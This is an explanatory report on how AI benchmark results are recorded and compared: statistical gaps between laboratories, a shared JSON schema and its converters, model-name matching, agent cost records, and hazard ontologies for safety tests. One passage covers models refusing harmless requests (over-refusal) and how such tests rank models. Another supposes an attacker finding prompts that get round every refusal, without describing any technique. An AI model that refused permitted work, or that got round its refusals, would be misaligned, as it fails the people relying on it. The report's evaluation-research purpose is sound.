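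The threshold also does not account for sampling error. GPQA Diamond, a science test, has 198 questions. If two laboratories tested a model with a true accuracy of 84% on separate random sets of that size, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(2 × 0.84 × 0.16 / 198), or 3.7 points, and a gap of more than five points would appear about one time in six. Real laboratories use the same questions, which reduces the variation, but a model whose answers vary between runs can still exceed the threshold by chance. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a two-point gap would be roughly three standard errors for a model with 50% accuracy, but the rule would not flag it. The rule would have flagged the initial 6.5-point gap between Singapore and the US in the government institutes' pilot, but not the remaining 1.6-point gap between the UK and the US, which probably also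 exceeded sampling error.

A better rule would be to compare each gap with its standard error, which requires knowing at least the number of questions. Instance-level data would be more useful than that number alone. On average across formats, 30% of Batzner and colleagues' records give the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate.

### Safety benchmarks and the tests that are missing

In Reuel and colleagues' breakdown by subject, results that come only from the model's developer account for 15.1% of reporting on agentic benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Outsiders apparently supply or check almost all the public safety scores in the collection.

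The boundaries of the safety category are somewhat unclear. A language model assigned subjects to the benchmarks from their names alone, and reviewers then corrected 17 of them by hand. The model had labelled JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge answers, as a law benchmark. The reviewers also added the safety label to several hacking tests, including Cybench, which the model had filed under software engineering. The 0.8% therefore combines tests of capability, such as cybersecurity tests, with tests of whether a model refuses requests.

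*Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers*, from the EvalEval Coalition, acknowledges a more serious problem, which is that undisclosed evaluations are absent by definition. Developers and governments keep some tests of dangerous capabilities private, partly because the questions could help someone do harm, and these tests may matter most to a decision about releasing a model. The 0.8% therefore describes only public benchmarks, which an outsider can run without the developer's help if the model is available, and cannot show that outsiders do most safety testing. Safety results are also a small part of what laboratories publish. None of the 25 most frequently reported benchmarks in Batzner and colleagues' repository is mainly a safety test, and general tests of knowledge, maths and instruction-following dominate the top of the list.

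Both samples also lean towards well-known commercial systems. In Batzner and colleagues' repository, five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems, excluding human baselines. Reuel and colleagues say their sample over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. The repository's count of 22,235 models is probably too high, because "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear as separate entries with about 600 results each.

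For tests that are not public, the main source is often the developer's system card, which describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reviewed how developers report outside assessments and found wide variation, even between documents from the same company. System cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods, and some analyses suggest that the quality of reporting has declined. Evaluators such as METR and Irregular sometimes publish fuller accounts of their own work. A collection that took its data only from system cards would record settings as missing even when the evaluator had published them.

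## How a shared schema for evaluation results works

Harnesses often log settings that never reach a leaderboard or a paper. A shared schema gives those settings a fixed place, and conversion programs copy them there. Every Eval Ever, the schema that Batzner and colleagues designed, stores each evaluation run of one model as a JSON file (a text file of named fields and values). An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers. Version 0.2.2, which the project was reviewing in July 2026, has five blocks:

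| Block | Main fields | Why it matters for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Organisation, origin of the score, evaluator's relationship to the developer | Developers may prefer settings that suit their own models |
| Model and access | Developer, model name, online platform or local software | The same model can give different outputs on different services |
| Generation settings | Temperature, token limit, number of samples, stop sequences | A change in any of these can move the score |
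| Results | Metric, direction, type, range, score, uncertainty | Two numbers may be on different scales, or one may be worse when higher |
| Individual items (optional) | Prompt, correct answer, output, score, tokens used, errors | An analyst can find the questions on which two runs disagree |

Batzner and colleagues chose the fields after getting structured feedback from about 40 researchers and less structured comments from about 110. They included a field only if it already appeared in some harness or published result, and if most contributors thought it was necessary and expected that others could report it. These criteria make the schema easy to fill in, but they exclude useful information that nobody reports yet.

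In the source block, contributors state whether they ran the test or copied the score from a leaderboard or paper. They also state the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer, but the categories for this field are inconsistently defined. Batzner and colleagues allow "first party" (the developer), "third party" (someone independent) and "self" (whoever contributed the record), so a developer that submits its own results fits both "first party" and "self". Reuel and colleagues list "collaborative" instead of "self" for the same field. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* includes an unresolved complaint about the field. It also describes a proposal to fix the problem for LLM Stats, a site that gathers scores from elsewhere, by basing the relationship on the original evaluator instead of the site.

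The access fields matter because of cases like Pythia's blank answers on a HELM reasoning test. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, and the software was set to stop at the first one. The official run used Together, an online service, while the re-run used a local software library. Batzner and colleagues had to reconstruct this from HELM's own files and code, because the converted records showed only that the answers were blank.

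Recorded settings can also be misleading. For WikiFact, the factual recall test, HELM's official settings specified five answers per question, but its files contain only one. The re-run's files contain all five. A reader who compared only the settings would think the two runs had done the same thing.

For each metric, the schema records whether lower is better, because a score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic output but poor on many programming tests. Contributors can also enter ratings such as low, medium and high, which they convert to 1, 2 and 3. Anyone who averages these numbers assumes that medium is exactly halfway between low and high.

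### One test, two logs

Suppose that one laboratory runs LLaMA 65B on MMLU's US foreign policy questions with lm-eval-harness, and another does the same with HELM. lm-eval-harness writes a results file, plus a file of individual answers if the laboratory asks for one. HELM writes a folder with separate files for the settings, the requests to the model, the statistics for each question and the averages. Batzner and colleagues' converters take the schema's fields from these places:

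| Schema field | lm-eval-harness | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Harness version | `lm_eval_version` in the results file | No source file described |
| Model | `model_args` in the results file | `model_deployment` in `run_spec.json`, looked up in HELM's registry |
| Platform or software | Inferred from the type of model | Registry, or else inferred |
| Dataset | `dataset_path` in the results file | `scenario.json` |
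| Temperature, token limit | `generation_kwargs` in the results file | `scenario_state.json` and `run_spec.json` |
| Score | A key such as `acc,none` | Mean in `stats.json` |
| Uncertainty | Standard error, from a key such as `acc_stderr,none` | Standard deviation and count |
| Date of run | `date` in the results file | Earliest request in `scenario_state.json` |
| Individual answers | `samples_<task>_*.jsonl` | `scenario_state.json` and `per_instance_stats.json` |

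Some of these steps involve guesswork or can leave gaps. lm-eval-harness stores the model's details in one comma-separated line of text, and the converter looks for the part labelled "pretrained". It takes the metric's range from a table of known metrics and leaves the range blank if the metric isn't listed. The HELM converter guesses the platform if the registry has no entry for the model. If `stats.json` is missing, the finished record may contain no score.

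The finished records might look like this. All the values are invented for illustration.

| Field | From lm-eval-harness | From HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Model | huggyllama/llama-65b | meta/llama-65b |
| Harness version | 0.4.2 | unknown |
| Access | Transformers library, run locally | Together |
| Temperature | absent | 0 |
| Token limit | absent | 1 |
| Metric | acc | exact_match |
| Score | 0.64 | 0.79 |
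| Uncertainty | Standard error 0.048 | Standard deviation 0.41, 100 questions |

A reader can see at once that the harness, access route and metric differ. To judge whether chance could explain the 15-point gap, the reader first has to convert HELM's standard deviation to a standard error, which is what the other record gives. If HELM's figure describes the spread across questions, its standard error is 0.41/√100, or 0.041. If the two runs were also independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.048² + 0.041²), or 0.063. The gap is 2.4 times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But this calculation is wrong if HELM's figure describes the spread across repeated runs, and the reader can't tell which spread is meant from the name "standard deviation" alone.

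The records do not show which difference caused the gap. Neither has a dedicated field for the rule used to pick the model's answer, so only someone who knows both harnesses would realise that "acc" here means comparing probabilities and "exact_match" means checking written text. They would also know that the missing temperature does not matter here, while others might mistake it for a failure to disclose.

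The item files help because they contain the prompts and answers. The schema provides a *sample hash*, a code computed from the prompt and the correct answer, to pair the same question across runs. This is safer than using question numbers. For Entity-Matching, the official run and the re-run had selected different product listings, so none of the hashes matched. The question numbers matched for all 1,000 items, so joining by number would have paired unrelated products.

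In the MMLU example, however, the hash has the opposite fault. The same question gets different hashes because the two harnesses' prompts differ slightly. The analyst would find no items in common, just as in Entity-Matching, even though the questions were identical. The lm-eval converter also keeps a separate hash of the question, but Batzner and colleagues describe no equivalent for HELM, so the analyst would have to match the questions by their wording.

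The conversion loses some information. For a multiple-choice question, the lm-eval converter reports the option with the highest log probability as the model's answer. Batzner and colleagues describe no field for the other options' probabilities, so an analyst would need the original log to remove the penalty for longer options. If an item has no numeric score, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer as incorrect, which makes a scoring failure look like a wrong answer. The converter also writes a separate record for each task. lm-eval-harness treats every MMLU subject as a task, so anyone who wants a single MMLU score must combine 57 records and choose how to average them.

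Before a record enters the repository, a validation program checks that it has the required fields, that their types and values are permitted, and that any companion file exists. Both invented records could pass these checks. Pythia's blank answers could pass too, because the program does not check whether the test worked.

### What the design choices cost

Batzner and colleagues accept partial records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. A contributor must identify the source, harness, model and benchmark and give a score, but can leave out the generation settings. If the value of a required field isn't known, contributors write "unknown". As a result, the repository records missing values in two ways. In the field for the inference platform, 184,929 rows have no value and 42,260 have "unknown". An analyst who searches for only one will undercount the missing values.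 In July 2026 the EvalEval Coalition was still deciding whether "unknown" should be the default for every type of field, including numeric ones.

Every run also gets its own random identifier, and the repository does not merge runs that look alike. LLaMA 65B's two conflicting MMLU scores are therefore both valid records, with different harness fields. This preserves disagreements that a stricter database might remove as errors, but analysts have to find the true duplicates themselves. If two contributors copy the same score from one leaderboard, it will count twice in an average and may look like independent confirmation. The validation program warns of likely duplicates but still accepts them.

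A second, readable identifier combines the benchmark, the model and the time someone created the record. One reviewer pointed out that resubmitting the same result produces a new time, and so a new identifier. The identifier also leaves out the settings. An analyst therefore cannot use it to tell a repeated run from a repeated submission.

Accepted records never change, so earlier analyses remain reproducible. Under the proposed procedure for corrections, a contributor adds a new record and links the old record to it, and maintainers mark withdrawn records without deleting them. Anyone who downloads the data has to filter out the replaced and withdrawn records.

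New versions of the schema can add fields, and old records stay valid under the version in which they arrived. An analyst who finds a new field blank in an old record therefore needs to check the version before concluding that the laboratory withheld the information. Contributors can also put information that has no field of its own into free-form "additional details". The lm-eval converter does this with the number of solved examples in the prompt, even though the institutes' protocols differed on that number in the 2024 pilot. Free-form fields preserve information, but one contributor can write "num_fewshot: 5" and another "five-shot", and a program will not treat them as the same value.

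The July 2026 review had 79 comments, all unresolved. One of the more serious was that a record of an average, such as "Mean win rate" across a suite of tests, has the same structure as a record of one test. A program that adds up results can therefore count the same evidence twice. The reviewer who raised this had to guess which entries were averages.

### Matching names and placing scores

The two invented records also used different names for LLaMA 65B. Evaluation Cards tries to fix such mismatches. It first makes all letters lower case and replaces punctuation and spaces with a single separator, so "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" become the same. It then looks for the original name in a table of known aliases, and then for the simplified name. If neither is there, it removes certain known endings and tries again. If there is still no match, it leaves the name unchanged in the data and flags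 it for a person to check.

A shared schema can map "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to one model. The suffix "0613" identifies a dated version, and developers sometimes change a model between versions. Evaluation Cards therefore keeps the original name and records the date in a separate field. In one example from Reuel and colleagues, "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" becomes GPT-4o with the variant "2024-11-20". An analyst who ignores the variant could mistake an update to the model for a disagreement between laboratories.

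Removing endings from model names carries a similar risk because it merges quantised copies of a model, which store its numbers at lower precision to save memory, with the original. Batzner and colleagues list quantisation among the possible causes of small differences they could not explain in their re-runs, so the merged name can hide the reason for a difference in results.

Reuel and colleagues measured the program's matching accuracy by drawing 200 names of each type at random and checking its decisions by hand. It was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. None of these percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 200, so the true denominators are unclear. The sample also came from the data they used to develop the matching rules, so accuracy on new data could well be lower.

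A score is filed correctly only if all three of its names are matched correctly. If the errors were independent, that would happen for about 66% of combinations (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774). The share of actual results could be higher, because a few popular benchmarks account for many results and their names are probably easier to match. Still, benchmark names are matched least reliably. Merging two different benchmarks creates false disagreements, while splitting one benchmark in two hides the fact that several laboratories have tested it.

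Evaluation Cards then places every score in a hierarchy of five levels. Reuel and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH:

| Level | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Benchmarks with a common subject or origin | MATH |
| Composite | A published collection of benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
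| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The full path shows that 0.994 is the score on one split of one version of MATH. Elsewhere, Reuel and colleagues give 98.9% as Artificial Analysis's MATH-500 score for GPT-5, and the different splits may explain the mismatch.

The hierarchy also helps separate averages from individual benchmark scores. A HELM record for GPT-4o contains a mean score of 0.634 and scores on five benchmarks, including 0.713 on MMLU-Pro. Evaluation Cards splits the record into six results, marks the mean as a summary and leaves it out of overall rankings. The levels are not yet consistent, though. By Reuel and colleagues' definition, MMLU is a family, while a suite such as HELM Capabilities is a composite. But the finished MMLU-Pro record names HELM Capabilities as the family.

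Matching at the wrong level can attach the wrong documentation to a correct score. In another of their examples, the model Kimi K2 Thinking scores 0.8434 on GPQA Diamond, which is exactly 167 of 198 questions. The program attaches a benchmark card for GPQA as a whole, which describes 448 questions. A reader who calculated the sampling error from that card would underestimate it by about a third. Name matching also cannot establish whether two correctly named benchmarks measure the same ability.

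### What other formats record

Every Eval Ever has several neighbours, and they differ mainly in what one record describes.

| Format | One record describes | Scores | Run settings | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | One run in the Inspect harness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every Eval Ever | One run from any source | Yes | If known | Optional |
| OpenEval | One test item and all the responses to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
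| Hugging Face Community Evals | One score on a model's page | Yes | Only in notes or through a link | Only through a link |
| Eval Factsheets | One evaluation method | No | Describes the general protocol | No |

An Inspect log comes directly from the harness, so nobody has to reconstruct the run later. It contains the package versions, the steps the model followed, the settings and every sample. If another model graded the answers, the log can also include the grader's name and instructions, which the converter copies into Every Eval Ever. But Inspect logs cover only runs made with Inspect.

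OpenEval organizes results by item rather than by run. According to its paper, *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation*, the repository has more than 225,000 items and 8 million responses, or about 36 per item. Each item lists the responses of different models, and each response has its own prompt, settings and scores. An analyst can easily find which models fail a particular question, but must gather responses from many items to learn how one laboratory conducted a whole run.

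OpenEval has a field for the log probability of a response, which an analyst could use to apply a different scoring rule. But in the published example, the value is 0.0 and the list of tokens is empty. A log probability of zero would mean that the model assigned its whole answer a probability of 1, so the value is almost certainly a placeholder, and a program could easily process it as a measurement.

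Hugging Face's Community Evals requires far less information. Contributors add a small file to a model's page, and only the dataset, task and value are required. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* gives the example of a GSM8K score of 96.8 with the note "8-shot CoT", meaning that the prompt included eight solved examples and the model wrote out its reasoning. The example omits the metric, token limit and harness, but a file can also link to the full Every Eval Ever record. A conversion tool creates these files for four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K.

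Before submitting anything, the tool looks for existing scores on the same dataset and task. If it finds a different score, it flags the conflict for a person to review, whereas Every Eval Ever would store both scores. A model's author can also hide results on the model's page, so a reader who looks only there may see a favourable selection. Community Evals goes further than Every Eval Ever in one respect, because each registered benchmark has a file, in Inspect's format, that describes how to run it. Laboratories that follow this file will agree on much of the protocol before they test.

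*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) instead provides a form with 27 questions about an evaluation's purpose, content, structure, method and reliability. A completed form, or factsheet, has no results for particular models. The factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, records that GPT-4 judges the answers and agrees with human preferences 80% of the time. A run record might name the judge, but a reader would need the factsheet to know how far to trust that judge. Laboratories that follow the documented method can use one factsheet for every run of the same test, so they don't have to repeat the information.

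### Records of agents

An agent's score depends on more than the model and the prompt, so its record needs more fields. The Every Eval Ever converter for Inspect logs copies the available tools, the plan, the run limits, the retry settings and the configuration of the sandbox (the isolated computer environment in which the agent works). The item file can hold the full transcript, including every tool call and its output, along with token counts and running times.

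The converter labels a sample "agentic" if its transcript contains a message from a tool. An agent that had tools but refused the task at once would therefore appear as an ordinary single answer. This could be a serious error in a safety test, because an analyst who selected only the agentic samples would exclude many of the refusals.

Batzner and colleagues used the repository to compare agents' costs with their performance. CocoaBench tests digital agents, and CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce published research results.

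| Benchmark and model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 | Codex | 45.1% | $111 |
| CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 45.1% | $166 |
| CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 | Cocoa Agent | 36.6% | $342 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |
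| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |

With GPT-5.4, Codex matched OpenClaw's accuracy at two-thirds of the cost. Cocoa Agent cost three times as much as Codex and scored lower. A table listing only accuracy would have shown Codex and OpenClaw as tied.

Batzner and colleagues also conclude that a scaffold's effect can depend on the model, because Opus 4.5 was more accurate with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.1 was less accurate. The accuracies fit a test of 45 tasks, so Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks with Claude Code and Opus 4.1 solved four fewer. If the runs were independent, the first difference is more than three standard errors and the second is less than one. The data therefore suggest that Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 much more than Opus 4.1, but not that it harmed Opus 4.1.

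The cost fields need better definitions too. All the CocoaBench accuracies fit a test of 153 tasks, so dividing the total cost by the average cost per task should give about 153. Even allowing for rounding, the result is at least 158 for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and at most 134 for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Either some averages leave out certain tasks or some totals include extra attempts. Dollar costs also change when a company changes its prices, so token counts are a better basis for comparing runs from different dates.

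### The case for releasing individual answers

OpenEval's developers call item-level data "essential to the science of AI evaluation". The unresolved gap between the UK and US scores on GSM8K is one reason to agree. Analysts can also use item-level data to re-score old answers, compare a judge model's grades with human grades, or estimate each question's difficulty.

They can also help to separate randomness from faults. Batzner and colleagues do this for WikiFact, where repeated runs gave the same score on about 92% of items. Suppose that a model has a probability p of getting an item right in any one run. Two independent runs agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

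P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.5 they agree half the time, and at p = 0.04 they agree about 92% of the time. Averaged over items with different values of p, the formula becomes

average agreement = p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2 Var(p)

where p̄ is the mean of p and Var(p) its variance. The variance cannot be negative, so the first two terms give a minimum. If two supposedly identical runs agree clearly less often than that, randomness is not enough to explain the difference and an analyst should look for a fault. The formula fits WikiFact only roughly, since one run had one answer per item and the other had five.

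Item-level data are not "essential" for some purposes, however. Token and word counts were enough to reconcile the two perplexity scores for Llama 2 7B, and a harness field is enough to warn a reader about LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores. Item-level data are also not always sufficient. They showed that Pythia's official answers were blank, but not why they were blank.

Laboratories also have reasons to keep items private. Bordes and colleagues point out that public test data can end up in a model's training data, so the model may recall answers instead of working them out. ImageNet's organisers, for example, withheld the labels for 100,000 test images. An item file in the Every Eval Ever format contains the prompt and the correct answer, so publishing one for a private test would reveal the answers. Items taken from real use can expose personal information. A transcript of a successful cyberattack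 from a dangerous-capability test could serve as instructions for another attack. However, Bordes and colleagues also note that outsiders cannot reproduce a result if the items are kept private.

Laboratories could release some item-level data without the text. The significance test for two runs requires only a list of which questions each run got wrong, so two laboratories that hold the same private questions could exchange a hash of each question with a score of 0 or 1. They would have to hash the question without the surrounding prompt, or different prompts would again produce different hashes. Version 0.2.2 does not readily allow this, because every row in an item file must include the input. A file of only hashes and scores also could not be used for re-scoring, and anyone who guessed a question's exact wording could check whether it was in the test.

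## Ontologies of capabilities, hazards and risks

An analyst who searches shared records for tests about chemical weapons will miss one called "Advanced Chemistry Quiz", even if a high score on it is a warning sign. The five-level hierarchy of Evaluation Cards mostly traces a score to its benchmark and the benchmark's parts, so it does not solve this problem. An ontology describes what the tests are about and how their subjects relate, so a program can find tests on one subject whatever they are called.

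Biology has two well-known ontologies. Laboratories that study yeast, mice or people use terms from the Gene Ontology to describe what genes do, and geneticists use terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology to describe patients' abnormalities. Each term has an identifier, a written definition and links to other terms. In the Gene Ontology, "DNA repair" is a kind of "DNA metabolic process", so a search for genes involved in DNA metabolism also finds genes that a laboratory labelled only with DNA repair. The inference doesn't work in reverse, because a gene involved in DNA metabolism may have nothing to do with repair.

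A program that confuses "is a kind of" with "is part of" will draw false conclusions. For example, knowing chemistry is part of being able to make a chemical weapon. If a program treats it as a kind of weapon-making ability, it will conclude that everyone who knows the chemistry can make the weapon, when many of them could not.

### Mappings between vocabularies

Organisations seldom agree on one vocabulary, so they also need mappings between several. The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) is a file format for these mappings. IBM uses it in AI Atlas Nexus, formerly Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools that link different lists of AI risks. According to IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, a mapping file starts with information about the whole set, such as its licence, date and the abbreviation for each vocabulary, then lists one mapping per row. A sample row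 links "Violent Crimes", a category from the safety benchmark AILuminate, to IBM's "Harmful output". It also gives the type of relation, the author, the date and the method, in this case manual.

Most of the relations come from SKOS, a web standard for vocabularies:

| Relation from A to B | Meaning | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A and B are interchangeable | Merge them |
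| Close match | A and B are interchangeable for some purposes | Merge them only for those purposes |
| Broad match | B is broader than A | Count tests of A under B, but not the reverse |
| Narrow match | B is narrower than A | Count tests of B under A, but not the reverse |
| Related match | A and B are associated in some other way | Look at both, but count them separately |

If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C, but the same inference can't be made from close matches. For example, the record for "Toxic output" in IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* has close matches to two categories from NIST, the US standards agency. One covers dangerous, violent or hateful content, and the other covers obscene, degrading or abusive content. A program that treated both close matches as exact would merge the two NIST categories.

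The direction of a mapping also matters. The sample file is described as a mapping from IBM's list to AILuminate, but its rows map AILuminate to IBM's list. This mismatch doesn't affect a related match, which means the same in both directions. If the relation were a broad match, an analyst who relied on the description would mistake the narrower category for the broader one.

Comparing every pair of categories by hand is slow. AILuminate's 12 hazard categories and the 67 risks in IBM's list form 804 pairs. IBM's tools can propose mappings by measuring how similar two descriptions are or by asking a language model, but IBM calls human verification of the results "essential".

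### One hazard in four vocabularies

AI vocabularies differ in what they classify as well as in the names they use. AILuminate, from MLCommons, an association of companies and academics that develops benchmarks, tests how chatbots respond to prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) divides the hazards into physical, nonphysical and contextual. Contextual hazards involve content, such as sexual material, that is harmful only in some settings. Chemical weapons come under a physical hazard called "Indiscriminate Weapons (CBRNE)", short for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive.

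*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin et al., 2025) describes IBM's list, which groups risks by whether they originate in the input, during inference (when the model is running), in the output or outside the technology. Its closest category for chemical weapons is "Dangerous use". MIT's *The AI risk repository* (2024) has one taxonomy of risks by subject and another by cause. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024) quotes a NIST draft that had 12 categories, including "CBRN Information".

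| Vocabulary | Where help with a chemical weapon belongs | What the category describes |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Indiscriminate Weapons (CBRNE) | A response that enables, encourages or endorses making such weapons |
| NIST draft, 2024 | CBRN Information | Easier access to dangerous information |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Dangerous use | Use of a model solely to harm people |
| MIT repository, causal taxonomy | Presumably human, intentional, after deployment | Who caused the risk, whether on purpose, and when |

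None of these pairs is an exact match. AILuminate's category overlaps with IBM's, since weapons are one way of harming people, but each covers cases that the other does not. If a curious student asks how to make a nerve agent and the model gives a recipe, the response fails AILuminate even though the student intended no harm. Using a model to plan a stabbing is dangerous use in IBM's sense but does not involve indiscriminate weapons. "Related match" is therefore the safest relation, but it does not justify adding up scores.

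The written definitions also clarify cases that the hazard names leave unclear. Under AILuminate's rules, a response may describe how people create or use chemical weapons, provided that it does not enable, encourage or endorse making them. Illegal manufacture of firearms counts as a nonviolent crime. Annotators only have to decide whether a response is unacceptable under any of the 12 hazards, not which hazard it belongs to. A model's score for indiscriminate weapons therefore describes its responses to prompts about those weapons, and some of the failures counted could concern another hazard.

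Ghosh and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be. They state that their taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". However, IBM's software loads AILuminate's hazards with the same command it uses for risks. A reader who sees them there could mistake a model's share of bad responses for an estimate of how dangerous the model is.

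The Intelligence Task Ontology groups benchmarks by task, such as question answering, so it describes a test's form better than its relevance to safety. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has separate concepts for a risk's source, its consequences and the controls that reduce it, which helps when two tests concern the same hazard but measure different things.

### A refusal test and a knowledge test

Suppose that one test asks a model for help with making chemical weapons and reports the share of requests it refuses. Another is a multiple-choice quiz, with four options per question, on the chemistry involved. Both deserve the label "chemical weapons". Here are the results of two invented models:

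| Model | Requests refused | Quiz answers correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 62.5% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 70% |

Model B agrees to more of the dangerous requests and knows more of the chemistry, but averaging the scores under the hazard label makes it look safer. Every Eval Ever has a field that records whether lower scores are better, but it does not prevent this mistake because a higher score counts as better performance on both tests.

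Reversing the quiz score would put the models in the right order, but the average would still treat ten points of refusal as worth ten points of ignorance. The two properties work together, since a model that agrees to help is not much use to an attacker if it doesn't know the answer. A crude estimate of how often a request gets useful help is

P(help) ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × knowledge

This gives 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, for Model A and 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%, for Model B. If an attacker finds a prompt that gets around all refusals, the first factor becomes 1 and the estimates rise to 30% and 80%. Even 30% is too high for Model A, which would get 25% by guessing. The formula assumes that quiz knowledge translates directly into practical help and that the model is equally likely to refuse whether or not it knows the answer. Neither assumption is likely to be true, so the formula illustrates why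 both scores matter but does not measure risk.

To keep the tests apart, an ontology needs several relations besides the shared hazard:

| Relation | Refusal test | Knowledge quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns hazard | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Measures | Refusal of harmful requests | Knowledge of chemistry |
| Which is a kind of | Safeguard | Capability |
| For this hazard, a higher score suggests | Less risk | More risk |
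| A score can mislead if | The model tries to help but fails | The model refuses to answer the quiz |

The factsheets by Bordes and colleagues already separate capabilities from properties such as safety. In AIRO's terms, the refusal test evaluates a control and the quiz evaluates a possible source of risk. An ontology can also declare "safeguard" and "capability" disjoint, meaning that nothing can be both, so that a program can flag any record that lists the same property under both.

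An ontology has to record whether a higher score is better or worse for each combination of test and hazard. A high score on a chemistry quiz suggests more risk if the question is whether a model could help a poisoner, but it is good for a school that wants a chemistry tutor. If the ontology labelled the quiz itself "higher is worse", the school would mistake a good result for a bad one.

The last row of the table requires more data. A quiz score of 30% could mean that the model doesn't know the chemistry or that it declined to answer, and an attacker may be able to overcome a refusal more easily than ignorance. Records should therefore count refusals and wrong answers separately. In the refusal test, readers could mistake incompetence for caution, because a model that tries to help but produces nothing usable might pass under a rule like AILuminate's.

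A model could also score 100% on the refusal test by refusing everything, including a student's request for homework help. Over-refusal tests check for this with harmless requests that sound dangerous. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with higher refusal scores tended to have lower over-refusal scores. An ontology that filed both kinds of test under "refusal", without recording whether a higher score means more or less refusal, would group tests that rank models in nearly opposite orders.

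The mistake in the example could easily happen in practice. Reuel and colleagues explain that Evaluation Cards shows risk labels that another program assigns to benchmarks using IBM's Nexus tools. Nexus can have a language model read a description of a dataset and choose the relevant risks. The model might reasonably give our refusal test and quiz the same label, "Dangerous use". That would help a reader find both tests, but not know whether a high score on each indicates more or less risk. IBM's own list calls the resulting error "Incorrect risk testing", which includes choosing a metric that measures the wrong risk for the context.

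### Whether a shared label means a shared construct

Some researchers argue that laboratories should find out what their tests measure before they standardise the names, because two tests with the same label may still measure different constructs. A shared label can even do harm by making an unjustified comparison look official.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this position in *Measuring what Matters*, although they reviewed benchmark design, not ontologies. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. A team of 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure (its "phenomenon",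 or construct), the task, the scoring and the claims.

| Finding | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Definition is contested, among those that give one | 47.8% |
| Phenomenon consists of several parts | 61.2% |
| Require a specific output format | 21.1% |
| Report uncertainty or use statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Give evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

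Reasoning was the phenomenon in 18.5% of the articles, or about 82 of them. An ontology that classifies benchmarks by what their designers claim to measure could correctly file all 82 under "reasoning", even though the label covers quite different skills. GSM8K, the maths test from the government institutes' 2024 pilot, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Its designers gave their own model a calculator, but as Bean and colleagues point out, the calculator is not built into the benchmark, so scores can differ depending on whether a laboratory provides one. Two laboratories could then use the same questions and label but measure different mixtures of skills.

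Desai and colleagues tested the objection. They grouped the benchmarks by what the designers claimed to measure, such as refusal, bias or knowledge, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. They measured similarity with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. They excluded eight benchmarks that separated the models poorly or had formatting problems, which left 48. Because one team ran all the models, differences between laboratories' protocols cannot explain the results.

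The labels failed in two ways. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often had near-zero or negative correlations with others in their group. Benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge correlated about as strongly across the two groups as within them, so these labels separated tests that rank models similarly.

An ontology that records the concept a test is meant to measure but not the test's format would leave out what was often the better predictor. In a regression on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format (multiple choice, free text with an exact answer, or free text graded by another model) and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between tests graded by a model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. SGBench-mcq,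 a multiple-choice test of refusal, grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with free-text tests of refusal.

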